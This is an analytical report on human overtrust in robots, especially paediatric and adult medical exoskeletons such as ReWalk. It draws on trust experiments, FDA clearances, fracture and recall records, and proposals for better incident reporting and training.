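According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the evacuation researchers concluded that robots in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or "clearly indicate when they are malfunctioning". Their experiment gives reason to doubt that such a warning would be enough, because some volunteers followed the robot even though an experimenter had told them it had broken down.

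That warning was weak, however. It came several minutes before the alarm, and the volunteers then found the robot lit up and apparently working again, so they may reasonably have concluded that somebody had repaired it. They had also been told only that it had broken down, when they needed to know that it had no information about where the exits were. But when the robot made obvious errors during the emergency, people began to question it.

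Timing also matters when a robot tries to regain trust. In simulated office evacuations with 319 participants, a robot that had made a mistake could restore people's trust by apologising, promising to do better or giving them another reason to trust it. This worked when the robot next asked for their trust, but not straight after the mistake. Warnings may work in a similar way, in which case a father should hear about the exoskeleton's limits at the foot of the stairs as well as on the day he collects it. This is only a plausible guess, because the simulations tested how to restore trust, not how to reduce it.

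Ullrich and colleagues tested two measures more directly. Before the imaginary holiday, each participant watched a short video of the feeding robot either succeeding or failing, and read either enthusiastic or disappointed customer reviews. At first, people who saw the robot fail gave it an average trust rating of 3.5, compared with 6.5 for those who saw it succeed. After one week of perfect feeding, the averages were 6.8 and 7.6. The reviews made a smaller initial difference, 4.7 compared with 5.3, which disappeared within a week.

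Neither measure had a detectable effect on how often people checked. Cats died in 52% of cases when the owner had seen the robot fail and in 64% when the owner had seen it succeed. The 12-point difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect of the video. If the two groups were about the same size, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 30 fewer deaths per hundred cats to six more. That range includes effects that would matter to a clinic, such as preventing ten accidents in a hundred.

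After the robot failed in the fourth week, people who had read the enthusiastic reviews unexpectedly trusted it less than people who had read the disappointed ones, by 3.0 to 3.9. They may have felt let down. If parents react the same way, too much praise from a clinic could lead families to abandon an exoskeleton after one bad stumble, even if it is still useful on level floors.

Ullrich and colleagues suggest that small harmless faults, or cues such as imperfect grammar in a robot's speech, might remind people that the robot can make mistakes, but they didn't test either idea. Imperfect grammar seems a poor cue for a device like an exoskeleton, because a parent can't learn anything about the motors from it. It might even make the robot endearing to the parent, as Ullrich and colleagues note that small quirks can make technology more likeable.

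Transparency and training have not been reliable safeguards either, judging by the 2025 experiment in which a robot contradicted people's memories and the trial with physicians in Pakistan. A specific correction might work better than general training. Researchers could test this with an exoskeleton by telling one group of parents that it cannot correct a misplaced foot, giving another group general safety advice, and comparing what the parents then let their children do while wearing it.

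### The limits on real danger

Aroyo and colleagues wrote in 2021 that little research existed on what happens when people trust robots too much. Part of the reason is that, as Wagner and colleagues point out, ethics boards restrict the risks in experiments. Studies of trust therefore usually put only money at stake, and Wagner and colleagues' own results suggest that a small bonus doesn't make people think much about risk. The smoke in the corridor was harmless, and the holidaymakers had no cat at home. None of these experiments shows whether people will accept a serious risk of injury because of a robot.

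To study exoskeletons, researchers could hold the child in a safety harness and see whether the father lets her climb. If he knows about the harness, he is right to think the climb is safe. If the researchers hide it from him, they deceive him about a danger to his daughter, which few ethics boards would permit. They could instead ask for his decision and stop the climb before the first step, but he might agree because he correctly assumes that nobody in a clinic would let her fall. His decision would then reflect his trust in the staff more than his trust in the exoskeleton, and he might decide differently at home.

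Beliefs are easier to study safely than dangerous decisions. Researchers could ask parents to predict how many of ten falls a fall monitor would detect, and pay them $10 for a correct answer to encourage careful thought. An adult volunteer would then roll off a low bed onto a mattress ten times while the monitor was running. Parents who said ten when the monitor detected seven would have overestimated it. The researchers could then lend them the monitor and record how often they still checked on their child at night, with a second, reliable alarm protecting the child. However, the parents would have to know about the second alarm, and might check less often because of it.

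## What records of devices in use can show

Experiments on overtrust have to be harmless, but people get hurt in exoskeletons, and regulators, manufacturers and clinical researchers record some of the injuries. To tell from a record whether someone overtrusted the device, an investigator first has to know what it could do at the time. What exoskeletons can do has changed since Borenstein and colleagues surveyed parents in 2017.

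### What exoskeletons are cleared to do

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical exoskeletons companies may market in the United States, and for what uses. The clearance in force at the time of the parent survey (FDA, 2016) allowed people with certain spinal cord injuries to walk in a ReWalk exoskeleton while a specially trained companion supervised them. People injured higher up the back could use it only in rehabilitation institutions. The clearance excluded sports and stair climbing.

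FDA (2023) then cleared the ReWalk for stairs and kerbs, as well as level surfaces and mild slopes. Users must be at least 18, and at home they still need a companion certified under the training programme. FDA (2025) set the same limits for a newer model, the ReWalk 7.

Other exoskeletons have narrower clearances. Cyberdyne promoted HAL for disabled children to use at home, but in the United States it is restricted to medical facilities, according to Innolitics' *K171909* (2017), a copy of FDA's record from that December. Patients there need trained supervision and a system that supports part of their weight, and they may not climb stairs. Another HAL record reproduced by Innolitics covers people with cerebral palsy aged 12 and over, again only in healthcare facilities. The Indego exoskeleton is also "not intended for sports or stair climbing", according to its record.

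None of these clearances covers a young child using a device to climb the stairs at home. The ReWalk is not cleared for children that young, and HAL is cleared only for use in a clinic.

### A false belief that became true

The ReWalk that the FDA cleared for stairs has the same hardware and software as the earlier American version. The manufacturer had disabled the stair function and has now enabled it. Europeans had been able to buy the device with that function since 2015.

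An American who tried to climb stairs in her ReWalk in 2017, believing it could climb them, would have overtrusted it. The same belief about a new ReWalk today would be correct, even though her judgment of machines had not improved. Researchers therefore need to know the country, the date and the version of the device before they can call a belief false.

They also need to distinguish what a machine could do from what its manufacturer lets it do. The woman in 2017 would have been right that the motors were capable of the task but wrong about what the exoskeleton would do when she reached the first step.

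News of a change can mislead people. In *Advancement in ReWalk Technology Achieves FDA Clearance* (2023), ReWalk Robotics announced that paralysed people were "no longer limited when encountering stairs and curbs". Someone with an older American ReWalk might assume from this that it can now climb stairs, even if nobody has enabled the function. The parent of a paralysed child might not realise that the clearance covers only adults.

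The change also affects how to interpret the parent survey, in which Borenstein and colleagues classified climbing as an unsuitable activity. Four of the children in their sample were 18 or older. If researchers repeated the survey today, a parent who expected an adult son to climb stairs in a ReWalk might be well informed. The original classification still makes sense for the younger children.

Users can still overtrust the exoskeleton on stairs after the stair function is enabled, but they are likely to make a different mistake. Suppose a man has climbed his stairs fifty times in a ReWalk with his wife behind him, and decides he no longer needs her there. He is right that the exoskeleton can climb stairs. But if he overestimates how safe climbing is without her, and so accepts too much risk, his overtrust falls under the mitigation clause.

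Judging his decision requires knowing how often ReWalk users fall on stairs, and the evidence behind the clearance doesn't provide a rate. The company surveyed European users and found 47 who had used the stair function, for 26 months on average, and had taken 18,038 stairs in total. That is about 15 stairs a month each, or less than one flight, so most of them were probably not using it to go up to bed every night.

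The company's customer database contained three adverse events on stairs between 2015 and May 2022. Dividing three by the 18,038 stairs would not give a valid rate, because the events came from all European users and the stairs from only 47 of them. Some events may also be missing. For example, a man whose wife caught him might not tell the manufacturer. Of the 85 people who joined the survey, 38 had not used the device on stairs. If they stayed off the stairs because they felt unsafe, the results describe the people best able to climb.

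### Falls, fractures and skin injuries

Studies of exoskeletons report few falls, partly because many don't report on safety. *Systematic review on wearable lower-limb exoskeletons for gait training in neuromuscular impairments* examined 87 studies and found information on adverse effects in only 36. Of those, 18 reported mild to moderate problems, such as skin abrasions, dizziness and tired arms. Only one reported that patients fell, and it recorded three who did.

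*Gait speed using powered robotic exoskeletons after spinal cord injury*, a review of 15 articles, also describes a study in which three participants fell. This is probably the same study as the one in the review of 87 studies, because both reviews mention forearm crutches and programming errors, but they attribute the falls differently. In the review of 87 studies, two patients fell while starting to walk with crutches and one fell because of programming errors. In the review of 15 articles, programming errors caused three falls by two participants, and faulty crutches caused more than ten falls by the third. If this is one study, at least one of the reviews has misreported the causes. The participants were caught by an overhead tether, which a family wouldn't have at home.

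Fractures are the more serious problem in these records. Lifeward, which now makes the ReWalk, says in its *ReWalk Important Safety Information* that a broken limb is the most common reportable adverse event, affecting fewer than 4% of users. That is close to the 3.4% that *Locomotor training using an overground robotic exoskeleton in long-term manual wheelchair users* cites from a review of exoskeleton studies.

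Many of these fractures don't seem to involve a fall. *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, a randomised trial, attributed two fractures to the exoskeleton, and both occurred while participants were first standing and stepping. X-rays suggested the heel bones might already have been broken. After the researchers added foot X-rays to their screening, they recorded no more fractures related to the device. Serious adverse events of any kind affected 15.4% of the exoskeleton group and 16.9% of the group receiving standard care. People with paralysis often have serious health problems anyway, so an injury to somebody who owns an exoskeleton may be unrelated to the device.

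Stationary gait trainers have a similar record. In the review *Occurrence and Type of Adverse Events*, the 18 studies that reported any adverse events described more than 47 cases of skin or soft-tissue damage, 21 of joint pain and one fracture. The patient with the fracture had completed 18 sessions in a Lokomat, a robotic gait trainer, without incident, but complained of knee pain at the start of the nineteenth. Tests showed low bone density, but not low enough to have ruled out the training.

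Such fractures are hard to connect with overtrust. A woman who breaks her heel as she stands up may have judged the exoskeleton correctly but misjudged the strength of her bones. If she had never heard that a few users in a hundred break a limb, she may have underestimated the risk, but she meets the two-part definition only if she also expected the exoskeleton to do something, such as keep the load off her heels.

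FDA's *TPLC*, an online summary of the agency's records for each type of device, lists 17 incident reports about powered exoskeletons from 2021 to 2025. Six have the code for a bone fracture, and codes for limb or hip fractures appear three more times, possibly on the same reports. Five reports date from the first three years and 12 from the last two. The increase could mean that exoskeletons became more dangerous, that people reported more of their injuries, or that more people had exoskeletons. In its annual filing for 2023, Lifeward notes that Medicare, the American public insurer for older and some disabled people, would cover personal exoskeletons from January 2024. FDA's summary doesn't include the number of users or hours of use, so it can't show which explanation is right.

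A clinical trial can record how many times a device is used. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* compared an exoskeleton called ABLE with unpowered leg braces over 100 training sessions each. There were 17 adverse events with the exoskeleton and 31 with the braces, mostly skin damage and pain. On these figures, a patient who expected fewer such problems with the exoskeleton would have been right. But the sessions were supervised, so they can't show what happens when a family uses the device alone.

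### Device failure, user error and use outside the instructions

Investigators usually sort incidents by cause. The falls from programming errors were device failures, as were two fires in 2020, or shortly before, when ReWalk battery packs ignited while charging. FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall ReWalk* (2021) lists device design as the cause. The recall covered 350 units.

The company associated the European stair events with other causes: users selecting the wrong mode, users not following the instructions, and a "short handle at the top step", which presumably means a handrail that ended too soon. Selecting the wrong mode is a user error, and not following the instructions is use outside them. The short handle is neither, because the fault was in the staircase. The company concluded that none of the events was "device-related".

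Sometimes the cause remains unknown. Of FDA's 17 exoskeleton reports, seven have no identified device or use problem and four have insufficient information. The codes that point to the user, for incorrect settings and improper procedure, appear once each. The manufacturer recalled the ReWalk Personal 6.0 in August 2017 after complaints of lower-leg bone injuries, but ICIJ's *Recall of ReWalk Personal 6.0*, which reproduces FDA's data, gives no cause. In *Safety and Feasibility of a Novel Exoskeleton for Locomotor Rehabilitation*, researchers couldn't determine when a participant had broken a heel or which device was responsible, because the participant had no feeling in either leg.

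Even a well-established cause doesn't show whether the user overtrusted the device, because a user can overtrust a device that is itself at fault. The recall letter included an instruction not to charge the batteries for more than eight hours at a time. Suppose an owner had left a ReWalk charging overnight because he believed it would switch itself off safely. If it had no such function, he would have satisfied the capability clause, but the record would still list the cause as device design.

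Taken literally, the capability clause means that even an owner who did everything right overtrusted her battery, because she believed it could charge without catching fire and it could not. That seems unfair, since she had no way of knowing about the defect. It is better to say that the battery could charge safely but occasionally failed. She then overtrusted it only if she underestimated how often it failed and would have refused the risk if she had known.

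User error is just as ambiguous. No known case includes a record of what an exoskeleton user expected before an injury, so we can't trace a real case from belief to harm. The case of the European user who selected the wrong mode comes closest, because the record at least includes a specific action. The beliefs in this table are invented, and the table assumes that the exoskeleton cannot recognise stairs.

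| What the user might have believed | What the mistake would be |
|---|---|
| He meant to select stair mode and thought he had. | A slip, with no mistaken belief about what the exoskeleton can do |
| He thought the exoskeleton would recognise the stairs and change mode by itself. | Overtrust under the capability clause |
| He knew the mode might be wrong, but thought the exoskeleton would steady him well enough anyway. | Overtrust under the mitigation clause, if it does steady him somewhat but not enough to justify the risk |

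The manufacturer's database would record all three as the same error. That is enough for an engineer checking whether the motors failed, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to redesign the buttons, correct a false belief or insist on a companion.

Records that someone used a device outside its instructions don't show whether that person overtrusted it either. A man may climb the stairs in an exoskeleton without the companion its instructions require because the telephone is ringing, even though he knows the device might not keep him safe.

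### What an incident record would need

An incident form could record most of what is missing. For the capability clause, it would need:

1. the function the person was counting on, in their own words;
2. whether that particular device, with its current settings, had the function;
3. whether the person would have done the same thing without the exoskeleton, or if they had known that it lacked the function.

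For the mitigation clause, investigators would also need to know how many falls the person expected and how many they would have accepted, as in the proposed parent survey. They would need the actual rate of falls too, which requires a count of uses. The ReWalk 7 has a web-connected wrist controller, so its manufacturer could perhaps collect the number of stairs each user takes, if users agreed.

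A clinic could ask users what they expect of the exoskeleton when they receive it and again every few months. After any incident, the clinic could compare the latest of these answers with what happened, rather than rely on memories formed afterward.

FDA once ordered a study that might have gathered some of this. *FDA Warns Wearable Exoskeleton Manufacturer Over Post-Market Surveillance Failures* (Brennan, 2016) reports that the agency wanted the ReWalk's manufacturer to monitor the device after it went on sale, because if it failed to prevent a fall, the user could be seriously injured or killed and a helper might be hurt too. FDA rejected or found deficient two of the company's study plans, and the company missed the deadline to begin. FDA sent it a warning letter in September 2015. The company's chief executive replied that it was in regular contact with FDA and expected to resolve the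 matter.

MedPath's *ReWalk Personal Device Postmarket Study* reproduces the eventual plan, which was to follow 60 adults for 12 months and record their falls, serious injuries and device malfunctions. The researchers also planned to ask users and companions open-ended questions about the training, and the answers could have shown what they expected of the exoskeleton. MedPath lists the study's status as unknown and gives no results.

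### Training and labels at home

American rules already require manufacturers to address some false beliefs. Under the rule for powered exoskeletons in the Federal Register (2015), the clinician, the user and the companion must all be able to identify safe environments, use every safety feature, and operate the device in the kinds of places it is meant for by the end of their training. The instructions must include the device's limitations, warnings against activities that increase the risk, and a summary of the adverse events in clinical tests. A patient can get a powered exoskeleton only through a licensed practitioner.

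This should work fairly well against the capability clause. If a father has to identify safe environments before he takes the exoskeleton home, the trainer can find out that he thinks the stairs are safe. The trainer must also teach every safety feature, and can use that time to mention any the exoskeleton lacks, such as protection from a fall off a jungle gym. But the rule doesn't explicitly require trainers to mention missing features, and a list of real ones won't necessarily correct someone who has imagined another.

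The mitigation clause is harder to address. A user could learn from a summary of adverse events that three people fell in a trial, but not how much the exoskeleton reduces his chance of falling on his own stairs. The manufacturer probably doesn't know that either, but a trainer can still set limits on use.

Tests after training can show that people understand a limit, but not that they will respect it months later. In a usability study for the stair clearance, 11 ReWalk users and 11 companions had a short, partial training session. They completed the test tasks without observed difficulty 99% of the time, and the vast majority answered the knowledge questions correctly, but they knew that researchers were watching. The postmarket study was supposed to check whether users were still proficient after 12 months, which would have been more informative about how they use the device at home.

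The clearance's companion requirement is another weak point because, as Borenstein and colleagues pointed out, nobody can enforce such rules at home. Lifeward's filing lists the need for a trained companion among the exoskeleton's disadvantages, so users have an obvious reason to go without one. A grandmother looking after a child for the afternoon may never have had the training.

A manufacturer can also disable a function, as the maker of the ReWalk did with stair climbing in the United States. This prevents its use whatever the user believes and whether anyone has read the instructions, although it wouldn't stop someone from trying to step up in walking mode. But for about eight years, Americans who could have learned to climb stairs safely in a ReWalk had to do without a function that Europeans were already using.
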